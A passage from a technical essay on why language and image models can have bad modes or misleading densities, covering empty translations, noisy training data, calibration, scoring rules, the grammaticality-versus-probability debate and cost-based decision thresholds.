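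*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a version that applies to language models. As a model generates a longer text, the text's average surprisal per token approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions the model produced while generating it. The proof assumes only that no possible token has a probability below some floor, such as 10^-10.

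This is weaker than the result for the coin, because those entropies depend on the text. Suppose the first word determines whether a model writes a repetitive list, with an entropy of 0.1 bits per token, or a story, with 3 bits. If both are equally likely, the average is 1.55 bits, but no text comes near it, so there is no single typical value to compare the mode with.

The theorem doesn't exclude degenerate modes either. If a model repeats a word with a probability of 0.99 at each step and has one alternative, the repeated word has a surprisal of 0.014 bits and the next-token distribution has an entropy of 0.081 bits. The difference is under 0.07 bits, so endless repetition can count as typical unless the allowed margin is smaller than that. The theorem is also about long texts, so it doesn't cover an empty translation, which consists of one end marker. Typicality explains how a correct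 distribution can have a strange mode, but it does not prove that any given language model has such a distribution.

### Contaminated training data

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found a simpler route to a bad mode, which works for short outputs too. Imagine that an input has N good outputs, all equally probable. A fraction ε of the training examples have been spoilt, and for these the output comes instead from a set of M bad ones, again with equal probability. A model that fits this data perfectly gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/M. A bad output is therefore the mode when

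ε/M > (1 − ε)/N, which rearranges to ε > M/(M + N).

Suppose there are ten bad outputs. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, the threshold is 10/30, so the mode is still a correct translation as long as less than a third of the data is bad. For a scientific paper, Yoshida and colleagues suppose that there are 2^100 good abstracts, as there would be if the writer faced a hundred independent choices between two wordings. The threshold is then 10/(10 + 2^100), or about 7.9 × 10^-30. One bad example in a trillion is far above that, so the perfect model's mode would be a bad abstract, even though only one in a trillion of its samples would be bad.

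Yoshida and colleagues call the bad outputs low-entropy distractors. There are few of them, so each keeps a relatively large share of the probability.

Good translations aren't all equally probable, and a bad output can be the most probable overall only if it is more probable than every good one. If half of all translators render a greeting the same way, a small amount of noise won't make a bad output more probable than that rendering. In a long sentence, though, even the most common wording results from many choices and has a tiny probability, so a bad output can still be more probable.

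Real corpora contain such noise. Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that many translation systems have trained on, has about 1.9 million German–English pairs. Yoshida found that in 0.39% of them, the German text contained at least one letter and the English text was empty. One of these German texts is 884 characters long. The empty string is the most common English "text" in the corpus. A probability of 0.39% is about 1 in 256, or 1 in 2^8, so if a sentence leaves the translator more than eight free choices between two equally good wordings, each good translation will be rarer than the empty one.

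A copy of the source is another distractor, since there is only one way to copy a sentence. If 1% of training pairs are copies, the copy becomes the most probable output once a sentence has about 100 equally probable translations. Yoshida cites an experiment by Ott and colleagues in which 1% of copies in the training data lowered a system's score by 3.3 BLEU with a beam of 20. When 10% of the pairs were copies, accuracy fell by more than half for every search method except greedy search.

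In these cases, "the true distribution" can mean either the distribution of the training data, errors included, or the distribution of correct translations. A model that returns nothing for 0.39% of sentences has learnt the Europarl distribution accurately, but errors in that data make it differ slightly from the distribution of correct translations. A bigger network trained on the same corpus would have the same mode, but cleaner data or a different decision rule could fix the problem.

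### What lay beneath the empty modes

Yoshida and colleagues extended Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to models with 7 billion parameters. LLaMA-7B in the table is a base model, trained only to predict text. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it that other researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
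| GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories | Final sentence of a five-sentence story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | Instructions | 7.7% |

Two patterns fit the explanation that each good output has a low probability because many good outputs share the probability. The translation model had an empty mode more often for longer source sentences, even though it gave the empty string a lower probability, because the probability of each good translation fell faster. Most of the instructions for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer. Some of the non-empty modes were also bad. LLaMA-7B's often repeated the instruction, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 instructions.

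If distractors merely hide the good outputs, removing the distractors should uncover them. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable output of a fixed length. The procedure leaves the model alone and changes only the set of candidates. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model gave these results:

| Length in tokens | Most probable output | Log-probability |
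|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 | Four people died | −9.22 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | −10.37 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 |

The logarithms are natural, so the empty output is only about five times as probable as the last translation, which is good.

Yoshida and colleagues judged the fixed-length modes to be almost always good, including those of the story model, provided there was room for a full sentence. They had expected that banning one kind of bad output might just expose another, such as endless repetition, but it didn't. However, the search was too slow for lengths above 12 tokens, and they relied mainly on reading examples, some of which are less impressive. When the search had to fill 12 tokens with "Now I'm your family", the mode was the same sentence between two hash signs. In another case, a sentence that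 means "leave your parents to me" became "Leave it to me to trust my parents."

For realistic lengths, they guided a beam search with a classifier that predicted how many tokens remained. They compared it with an ordinary beam search that could not stop before the required length. At the length of the human translation and with a beam of 5, the guided search found the more probable output for 62.5% of sentences and the ordinary search for 26.4%. The guided search also scored 63.9 on BLEURT, against 59.9, while BLEU was almost the same. So among outputs of the same length, the more probable ones were better. The guided search needed to know the length of the human translation in advance, so it was useful for investigation but not as a translation system.

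### Noise that spares the mode

Yoshida and colleagues also constructed the reverse case. They started with a uniform distribution over all good 100-word stories, then introduced a spelling error into each word independently with probability 1/10. Samples from a model that fits this data perfectly contain ten errors on average, but the mode contains none, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any one misspelling.

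Their figure of 10^-100 for the probability that a sample is free of errors is wrong. It is the probability that *every* word contains an error. The probability that no word does is 0.9^100, or about 2.7 × 10^-5. Their argument still holds, since only about one story in 38,000 would be free of errors.

In this example, the model is perfect and MAP decoding is the rule that works. MBR decoding still has the problem if its candidates are samples, because the chance that 1,000 samples include at least one clean story is under 3%. Yoshida allows that a suitable utility might choose a candidate with fewer errors than average, but if the text is long enough, every candidate will have some.

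The example also gives another possible reason why epsilon sampling, which deletes improbable tokens before each draw, improves translations. It may be correcting the model's estimates of rare tokens, or it may be removing rare errors that the model has learnt accurately from the data, and we can't tell which from the improvement alone.

### A task with one right answer

If bad modes arise because many good outputs share the probability, they should be rare in tasks with only one good output. One such task is morphological inflection, in which a program receives a dictionary form and a grammatical description and spells out the inflected word letter by letter. For example, the German *Bruder* ("brother") becomes *Brüder* in the genitive plural. Most words have only one accepted form, though a few have two, like "dreamed" and "dreamt" in English.

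Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, ran exact searches on two kinds of model in 90 languages. The mode was never empty with a Transformer, but it was empty for 2.03% of words with a neural version of a hidden Markov model, an older design. More thorough search did not reduce the Transformer's accuracy, which was 90.34% with greedy search and 90.37% with exact search. Greedy search missed the mode for only 0.68% of words, compared with 73.6% of sentences in Stahlberg and Byrne's translation test.

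The Transformer gave the empty string an average probability of about 0.0014, more than ten times LLaMA-7B's average of 0.00011 on instructions, so an unusually low probability for the empty string does not explain the Transformer's result. (Both averages are geometric means.) The empty string had no chance of being the Transformer's most probable output because the most probable inflection averaged about 0.54. With LLaMA-7B, the empty string was the most probable output for 70.7% of instructions, despite its much lower average probability. This comparison is rough because the two tasks are very different, but it supports the view that the number of good outputs matters more than the probability of the empty one.

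Zarma, spoken in Niger, was the exception. The hidden Markov model had only 56 training examples for it, and the mode was empty for 81.25% of the test words. The inflections the model produced and the empty string had almost the same average probability, just under 0.0002. A speaker of Zarma would put nearly all the probability on one form, so a perfect model could not have had these empty modes, and here they are evidence against the model.

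Forster and colleagues therefore left two explanations open. Translation models may have bad modes because translation has many right answers, or because the models need far more data than they get, perhaps more than anyone could collect. These explanations are hard to separate, since a task with more possible answers also needs more examples to learn.

### The same dispute about images

A similar argument arose in computer vision, over models that learn a probability distribution over images. Such a model looks like a natural way to detect anomalies, that is, inputs unlike the training data. The program computes the density of a new image and flags the image if the density is low. (Density is probability per unit of volume, and takes the place of probability when outcomes vary continuously.)

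*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that detecting unfamiliar inputs by their low density can fail badly. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers from another set, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 images. The detector did worse than random guessing at telling such pairs of datasets apart. Yet the same models never seem to generate house numbers.

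Typicality could explain why outliers get high density without any error in the model. In a high-dimensional bell curve, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell far from it. Images of house numbers might likewise lie in a region where the density is high but the total probability is negligible. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) therefore argued that when a density test fails to spot outliers, the model's probabilities need not be wrong.

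Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, went further and argued that the rule can fail even with the true density and even in one dimension. Their reason is that densities depend on how one describes the data. If an invertible function f gives each point x a new description, the new density is

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

in one dimension, so the density falls wherever f spreads points apart. Take squares whose sides are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Described by side, all squares have the same density. Described by area, a square with side s has a density of 1/(2s), so one with a side of 0.1 is nine times as "likely" as one with a side of 0.9. The squares are the same in both cases, and no one would want the verdict on which of them is odd to depend on the choice.

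Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable choice of coordinates can rank the data points by density in any order. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they also rely on density.

They also built an example from ordinary pixels. Almost all the pixels are shades of near-black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. (Their article gives the share of white pixels as 1001^-3, but the densities it reports require 1/1001.) A viewer would pick out the white specks as anomalies, but the rule flags only the dark grey, because the white pixels occupy a thousandth of the volume that the near-black ones do and so have the same density.

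Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) rejected this defence of the models in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, writing that "it is the model that is at fault". No one would expect to draw an image of a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many draws, so the true density of such images should be zero. A perfect model would then detect every house number, and describing the images in different variables would not change this, because a density of zero would still be zero.

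They also thought the appeal to typicality was arbitrary. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set contains sequences with about 75% heads and leaves out the all-heads sequence. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. So even if a set is small and captures nearly all the probability, that is no reason to treat whatever lies outside it as an anomaly.

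Their account of the error uses almost the same arithmetic as the contaminated abstracts. Let the true distribution be uniform over a million images, and let there be 10,000 unfamiliar images with a true probability of zero. A model that wrongly moves a fraction ε of the probability to the unfamiliar images will rate each of them above every real one if

ε > 10,000 / (10,000 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0099.

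The same threshold, M/(M + N), applies here, except that the error is in the model instead of the data. An error of 1% is enough, and it lowers the average log-probability of real images only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. A standard test on unseen data would barely show this, and 99% of the model's samples would look fine. A model can therefore generate images very well and still be a very bad detector.

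Le Lan and Dinh replied in the published version of their article that the slightest random noise in the photographs would make every density positive, and that the two sets of images may not be completely separate. This is a fair objection to the word "zero", but with so little noise, the density of a house number among photographs of animals would still be tiny in the usual pixel description. The noise alone doesn't explain why it came out higher than the density of the animal photographs. Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test the assumption that the sets are separate.

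Zhang and colleagues also showed that a model can be better at detection despite fitting the data worse, which makes detection a poor measure of a model. They took a trained image model as the "true" distribution, drew 40,000 images from it and briefly trained a second model on those. The second model was a worse fit, but it was better at telling those images from celebrity faces. It scored 0.98 and the true distribution scored 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

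Later work has not settled the matter. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, attribute the paradox to simple images, which vary in only a few ways. The density around them can be very high even though the region is so thin that it holds almost no probability, which would explain why the models never generate them. *Resultant* (2024) still described the fundamental causes as unresolved, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) approaches the problem through entropy.

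Text has no densities, so the argument about descriptions doesn't carry over directly. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that someone still has to decide which outputs count as the same. If a translation with a full stop and the same translation without one count as two outputs, they split the probability that a single output would have, and a different output may become the mode.

### What a bad mode leaves open

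The perfect-model argument depends on a claim about the true distribution, and that claim is sometimes false, as it is for the story model. Its training stories were much cleaner than a typical translation corpus, and each had a final sentence, yet the model gave an empty ending an average probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. Yoshida and colleagues accept that this "definitely represents model error", and suspect that fine-tuning had not fully replaced what GPT-2 had learnt earlier about where texts end.

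The same applies to a translation corpus with all the empty translations removed. Yoshida agrees that any probability on the empty string is an error judged by the filtered data, but he thinks it may be an understandable one, because truncated translations remain. In one Europarl pair, the German for "And the lyrics continue:" is translated into English as just "And". If translations in the training data sometimes stop after one word, a model may well give some probability to an empty translation.

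A bad mode also doesn't show how large the model's error is. With 2^100 good abstracts and ten bad ones, a model trained on perfectly clean data would have a bad mode if it wrongly put just 10^-29 of its probability on the bad ones. No training procedure comes close to that precision, and no reader of the samples would notice the mistake. A model that put half its probability on bad abstracts would also have a bad mode. Yoshida and colleagues don't claim that current models are free of error, and they note that programs can distinguish language-model samples from real text.

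## What counts as a fault in the distribution

Nobody can observe the true probability of each output, which would be the obvious standard for criticising a model's probabilities without appealing to its mode. A corpus usually contains one translation of a sentence, so it doesn't show how often other translators would have chosen different words. Critics instead compare many of the model's probabilities with many outcomes. They can check calibration, score the probabilities, or simulate data from the model, and a model that passes one of these tests can badly fail another.

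### Calibration

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For a yes-or-no event Y and a stated probability q, the requirement is

P(Y = 1 | q = r) = r for every value r that the model states.

Suppose rain falls on 210 of 700 days. Forecaster A says 30% every morning. Forecaster B says 80% on 200 of the days, 160 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 500, 50 of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated. But A always states the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, so A's forecasts can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Calibration doesn't measure how well forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones.

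A classifier can be accurate without being calibrated. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 on every question, its most probable answer is always right, but its stated confidence is 49 points too low. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes the same point about language models. With free text, a critic must also decide which outputs count as the same. The paper found that base models were "remarkably calibrated" when judged by the meaning of their answers, although they were trained only to predict tokens. This result covers four datasets and one kind of calibration.

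Other tests look at single tokens. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes one for 45 public models. It takes the most probable next token, with probability p, and replaces p with

g(p) = σ(a · logit(p) + b),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), σ is the inverse of that function, and a and b are two numbers fitted to data. The remaining tokens share what is left in their old proportions. If the correction improves predictions on fresh text, the original probabilities were miscalibrated.

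Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.8, a sensible alternative has 0.15 and a nonsensical one has 0.05. If such top tokens are right only 70% of the time, the correction changes the probabilities to 0.7, 0.225 and 0.075. The sensible alternative is still three times as probable as the nonsensical one, even if it is really a hundred times as common. The test can't detect this kind of error, which matters a great deal when sampling.

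### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a stated distribution and the outcome that occurred, and returns a loss. The rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can do no better, on average, than to state them. The Brier loss for a yes-or-no event is (q − Y)², where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

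Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it is zero when q = p. The logarithmic loss is −ln q(y), where y is the outcome. Its expected value is

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = H(p) + Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y)).

H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if q equals p everywhere. Maximum likelihood training minimises the logarithmic loss on the training data, so its target is the right frequencies.

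Accuracy is not a proper score. If an event has a true probability of 0.6, anyone who states more than 0.5 will be right 60% of the time, however wild the number:

| Stated probability | Accuracy | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 60% | 0.248 | 0.689 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.392 | 1.848 |

The two weather forecasters also get different proper scores. A third forecaster, C, sorts the days exactly as B does but says 100% and 0% where B says 80% and 10%.

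| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 30%) | Yes | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| B (80% or 10%) | Yes | 0.110 | 0.375 |
| C (100% or 0%) | No | 0.129 | infinite |

B has the lowest loss under both rules. C's overconfident forecasts have a much lower Brier loss than A's calibrated ones, but their logarithmic loss is infinite because C sometimes gave a probability of zero to what happened. Under every proper score, a forecaster minimises its expected loss by reporting the probabilities it believes, but two proper scores can rank two imperfect models differently.

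Scores rank models well, but a score alone also doesn't show how much of the loss is due to faults in the model. The lowest possible logarithmic loss is the entropy H(p), which nobody knows for English. A model with a loss of 2.5 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural) might therefore be nearly perfect or far from it.

### How a good score can hide bad samples

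Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a more surprising weakness, using an argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a model p that describes images very well and a model n that produces white noise. Mix them so that 99% of the probability goes to noise:

m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 n(x).

Of every hundred images drawn from m, about 99 will be noise. But since m(x) is at least 0.01 p(x),

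ln m(x) ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100,

and ln 100 is about 4.6. The mixture therefore loses at most 4.6 nats per image. For small colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the scores of competing models can differ by thousands of nats, so a table of results would hardly show the noise. Spread over the 3,072 numbers in such an image, the loss is at most 0.0015 nats per number.

The reverse is also possible. A program that stores the training images and returns them with imperceptible noise produces excellent samples, but it gives almost no probability to any new photograph, so its loss on unseen data is very high.

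Theis and colleagues did not conclude that the logarithmic loss is useless. The mixture can be good at filling in the missing part of a real photograph, even though it generates very bad samples. If the visible part is 20 nats more probable under p than under the noise model, the chance that it came from the noise is only about 2 in 10 million, so p determines nearly all of the answer.

With text, length makes the problem worse. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives a version of the argument in which a small share ε of the probability goes to uniformly random text. If ε is 0.01, the logarithmic loss rises by at most 0.01 nats for a whole text, however long it is. Suppose the texts are 1,000 tokens long, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the model has an entropy of 3 nats per token. The random texts have 10.8 nats per token, so the mixture's total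 entropy rises by about 78 nats. Doubling the length doubles that figure but leaves the limit on the loss unchanged. Comparing the entropy of the samples with that of real text would therefore reveal a fault that barely affects the loss.

### Checks by simulation

Predictive checks compare samples from a model with observed data. The statistician George Box argued that scientists should criticise a model by asking whether it could plausibly have produced the data they observed, and Andrew Gelman and David Blei later promoted such checks as a routine part of data analysis. Eikema and Aziz followed Gelman and Blei when they compared the lengths and word counts of translation samples with those of human translations.

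The procedure needs a statistic t, which can be any number computed from a text or a set of texts. In Aziz's formulation, t(Y) for a model sample Y should be distributed roughly like t(R) for a real observation R. Suppose that 12 of 100 real sentences are questions, and that the model produces a question 5% of the time. If a program draws 1,000 sets of 100 sentences from the model and counts the questions in each, only about four sets will contain 12 or more. The real data would be very unlikely under this model, so the model probably produces too few questions.

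A predictive check can find only the faults that its statistic measures. If half of the real texts have 10 words and the other half have 30, a model that always writes 20 words passes a check on average length but fails one on the spread of lengths. The program that returns stored training images would pass almost any check of this kind, while the mixture that is 99% noise would fail immediately. The logarithmic loss is poor for the program and good for the mixture, so it is worth using together with samples.

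### Faults that researchers have measured

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got round the problem of unknown true probabilities by inventing a language. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and declared its output to be the language. Since they could compute the exact probability of any sentence in it, they could train other models on samples and measure the error for each new sentence:

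error(x) = ln p_model(x) − ln p_language(x).

Models trained on a million sentences gave too little probability to most of the 500,000 test sentences, and the shortfall was greater for rarer ones. Part of this result is inevitable, because the average error over sentences drawn from the language can't be positive for any model. The error here is the log of the ratio of the model's probability to the true one, and its average is the negative of the KL divergence. For example, if two sentences each have a probability of 0.5 and a model assigns them 0.6 and 0.4, its average error is −0.02 in natural logs, even though it gives the first one too much probability.

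The rest of the error was avoidable. After about five passes through the training data, one model gave almost exactly the right probabilities to the sentences it had seen, however rare they were, but still underestimated the probabilities of new ones. Training on 30 million sentences reduced this underestimation, but the improvement levelled off. To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random changes to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model gave the badly damaged versions too much probability.

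This is relevant to whether epsilon sampling corrects bad estimates or removes rare errors that the model learnt accurately. The true probabilities of the damaged sentences in the invented language are known, and the model's estimates were too high, so the estimates were bad in at least this case. However, the models were small, and LeBrun and colleagues warn that the invented language probably has less structure than a real one.

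*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested much larger base models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on real text and code. It compared the average surprisal a model gives to its own samples with the average it gives to human writing. This is a predictive check with surprisal as the statistic. For a perfect model, the two averages would be equal.

Surprisal per token stayed level or fell slightly through human-written texts. It was higher in the models' own texts, and the gap grew with length. Because the models' texts were sampled, a search for the mode cannot have caused the growing gap, though it could have affected the earlier studies of exposure bias that Eikema and Aziz criticised.

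Cao and colleagues fitted a power law relating the gap to model size. The exponent was about −0.05 for encyclopaedia articles and stories, so a model ten times as large has a gap only about 11% smaller. For programming problems the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve the gap.

Their explanation is that a model sometimes produces a token that it met only once in training, and then has to continue from an unfamiliar context. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the probability of producing such a token after training on m tokens scales as m^(1/α − 1). With α near 1, as in ordinary text, the exponent is near zero, so the probability barely falls, because more data keeps adding new rare tokens. With α = 1.5, as in their code data, the exponent is −1/3. The fit is encouraging, but it is based on only three datasets.

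Matching surprisal doesn't guarantee that a model is good, for much the same reason that calibration didn't guarantee that forecaster A's forecasts were good. A model that gives all tokens the same probability has the same surprisal on its own random output as on Shakespeare's plays.

Misfit is harder to define when a model is compared with something other than text. In a cloze test, people see the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that words supplied by 75% of people received an average probability of only about 0.25 from language models. The models might be underconfident, but the people may also be applying a decision rule. If everyone thinks a word has a 40% chance of coming next and writes it down as their best guess, it will get 100% of the responses. The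 test doesn't measure how often writers use the word, which is what a model trained on text should match.

A user can also set the standard for a model's distribution by asking the model to sample from a stated mathematical distribution. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models often match the stated distribution poorly, and that extra training on such tasks improved all four model families tested.

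*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) judges models' probabilities by what is possible in the real world. Under some conditions, all the models tested did worse than chance at giving impossible events less probability than unlikely ones. For example, they gave more probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". This is a clear failure if the probability of a sentence should reflect the probability of the event. But the models learnt from text, where brakes and cars often appear together, and nobody knows which of these two odd sentences is more common there.

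### The dispute over grammar

Linguists have argued about a similar mismatch since the 1950s. Noam Chomsky used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical sentence that hardly anyone would say, to argue that grammaticality and probability are different. Researchers now disagree about whether language models can tell good grammar from bad, and much of the disagreement comes from how they get an answer from the model.

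In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 directly, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and repeated each one ten times. Of the 2,400 answers, 57.2% were correct and 74.7% were "yes". None of the models scored above chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers to the same sentence often changed. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences were far more accurate on the ungrammatical ones and more consistent.

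Some of the inconsistency is to be expected from random draws. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.75, repeated draws will produce both answers. But randomness didn't explain the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to a sentence, the share of yeses rose to 85%.

This design is flawed because the models had to answer a question about a sentence, which is a different task from assigning a probability to it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches in six models. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a program can read off the probabilities of "is" and "are", or it can ask the model which word is likely to come next. The results often differed, and reading the probabilities directly usually worked as well or better. Agreement got worse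 as the question moved further from next-word prediction. A wrong answer to a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model's probabilities for ordinary sentences are wrong.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) applied the direct method to Dentella and colleagues' material. They paired every sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue and checked whether the models gave the grammatical version the higher probability. The models got nearly all of these pairs right, except those with clauses nested inside clauses, on which people scored only 47.1%. Hu and colleagues also repeated the prompting test with the exact instructions the human participants had received. The two GPT-3 models still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people.

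Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people can judge a sentence without seeing another to compare it with. They argued that if probability reveals grammaticality, there should be a cut-off that separates good sentences from bad ones. The best cut-off they found in Hu and colleagues' data classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about the same as prompting. They also found that one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", had been wrongly scored as a correct choice of the letter C.

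Hu, this time with a partly different team, answered the cut-off argument with a theory. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), the probability of a sentence depends on its message m and on whether the writer expresses that message grammatically (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over m and g.

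If errors are rare, a grammatical sentence has roughly the probability of its message, and a version with an error has a small fraction of that probability. Suppose one message has a probability of 10⁻⁸, another has a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, and a particular error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable. The first message with the error then has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, which is still about 1,000 times that of the second message expressed grammatically.

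| | Grammatical version | Version with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Rare message | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁷ |

Within each row, the grammatical version is a thousand times as probable as the ungrammatical one. But the common message with an error is also a thousand times as probable as the rare message without one, so no probability cut-off can sort all four correctly. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

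A probability cut-off can't separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings in general. English has no longest sentence, and probabilities must sum to 1, so infinitely many grammatical sentences are less probable than any given ungrammatical string. Even a model that matched the frequencies of real text exactly would fail Leivada and colleagues' test. Their result is good evidence against judging grammar by a probability cut-off, but not evidence that the probabilities are wrong.

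Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese largely supported the theory. In the English data, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of matched pairs. When Hu and colleagues pooled all the sentences, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one never exceeded 75%, even after correcting for length and word frequency. Mistakes on matched pairs are more likely than those in the pooled comparison to be real faults in the distribution, provided that the two sentences carry the same message and writers don't make the grammatical error more often than they avoid it.

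In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) disputed the idea that low probability marks bad grammar. They tested eight models on 50 sentences of each of four kinds: ordinary ("a glass of cold water"), ungrammatical ("water cold"), strange ("cold tears") and nonsensical ("cold laptops"). If the idea were right, they reasoned, the ungrammatical sentences should have stood out. But all eight models gave the nonsensical sentences even less probability than the ungrammatical ones, and seven showed no significant difference between the ungrammatical and the strange.

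This shows that a low probability alone doesn't tell us its cause, so it is a mistake to infer bad grammar from it. But the comparison changes the message along with the grammar, so it doesn't refute the claim about matched pairs. It also doesn't show that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, since writers may well mention glasses of cold laptops less often than they put two words in the wrong order.

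More recent work suggests that judging a model only by its probabilities can underrate it. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of base models, using ordinary sentences and randomly scrambled versions of them. The classifier was better than string probability at recognising English sentences that people had labelled ungrammatical, and it was usually better in other languages too. On Swedish sentences, using activations from Gemma-2-9B, it ranked a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability. It was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. These models therefore encode something about grammar that is partly separate from how likely a sentence is, even though their string probabilities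 mix the two.

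## What counts as a fault in the decision rule

A system can have good probabilities and still make bad decisions. A classifier's decision rule is often a threshold, so the program flags a patient, a payment or an email if the predicted probability of disease, fraud or spam exceeds some number. Such a rule can go wrong by assuming that some errors are more or less serious than they really are. A decision rule can also ignore most of the distribution, as a translation program does when it returns the single most probable translation, or make the same choice every time in a task that calls for variety.

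### Deriving a threshold from the costs

The X-ray example compared the expected losses for one patient, and the same comparison gives a threshold for all patients. Let p be a patient's probability of having a disease, C_miss the cost of leaving a sick patient untreated, and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, which means treating a healthy one. The expected loss is p · C_miss without treatment and (1 − p) · C_FA with it. Treatment is the better choice when

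p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_FA, which rearranges to p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of disease, a miss has a loss of 20, and a false alarm has a loss of 1. The hospital should treat the patient, because the risk is above the threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8%. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with treatment and 0.1 × 20 = 2 without it. A program that picks the most probable class would call this patient healthy, because that class has a probability of 90%. That rule amounts to a threshold of 50%, which is right only if both mistakes have the same loss.

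The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the trade-off between errors that a threshold implies. As van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) explain in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, a hospital that treats everyone above a risk of 0.1 accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. A hospital that leaves the threshold at 0.5 accepts only one, even if nobody there chose that trade-off deliberately.

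All this assumes that p is accurate. If a model ranks patients perfectly but doubles every risk, a threshold derived from costs will lead to the wrong treatments, so this kind of rule needs calibrated probabilities.

### Throwing away the rest of the distribution

With more than two classes, a rule can fail even if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose a patient has a viral infection with probability 0.4, or one of three bacterial infections with probability 0.2 each, and the same antibiotic cures all three. The most probable diagnosis is viral, so a program that reports only that diagnosis gives the doctor no reason to prescribe the antibiotic, even though the probability that it would help is 0.6. Each bacterial infection is less probable than the viral one, much as each non-empty translation was less probable than the empty string.

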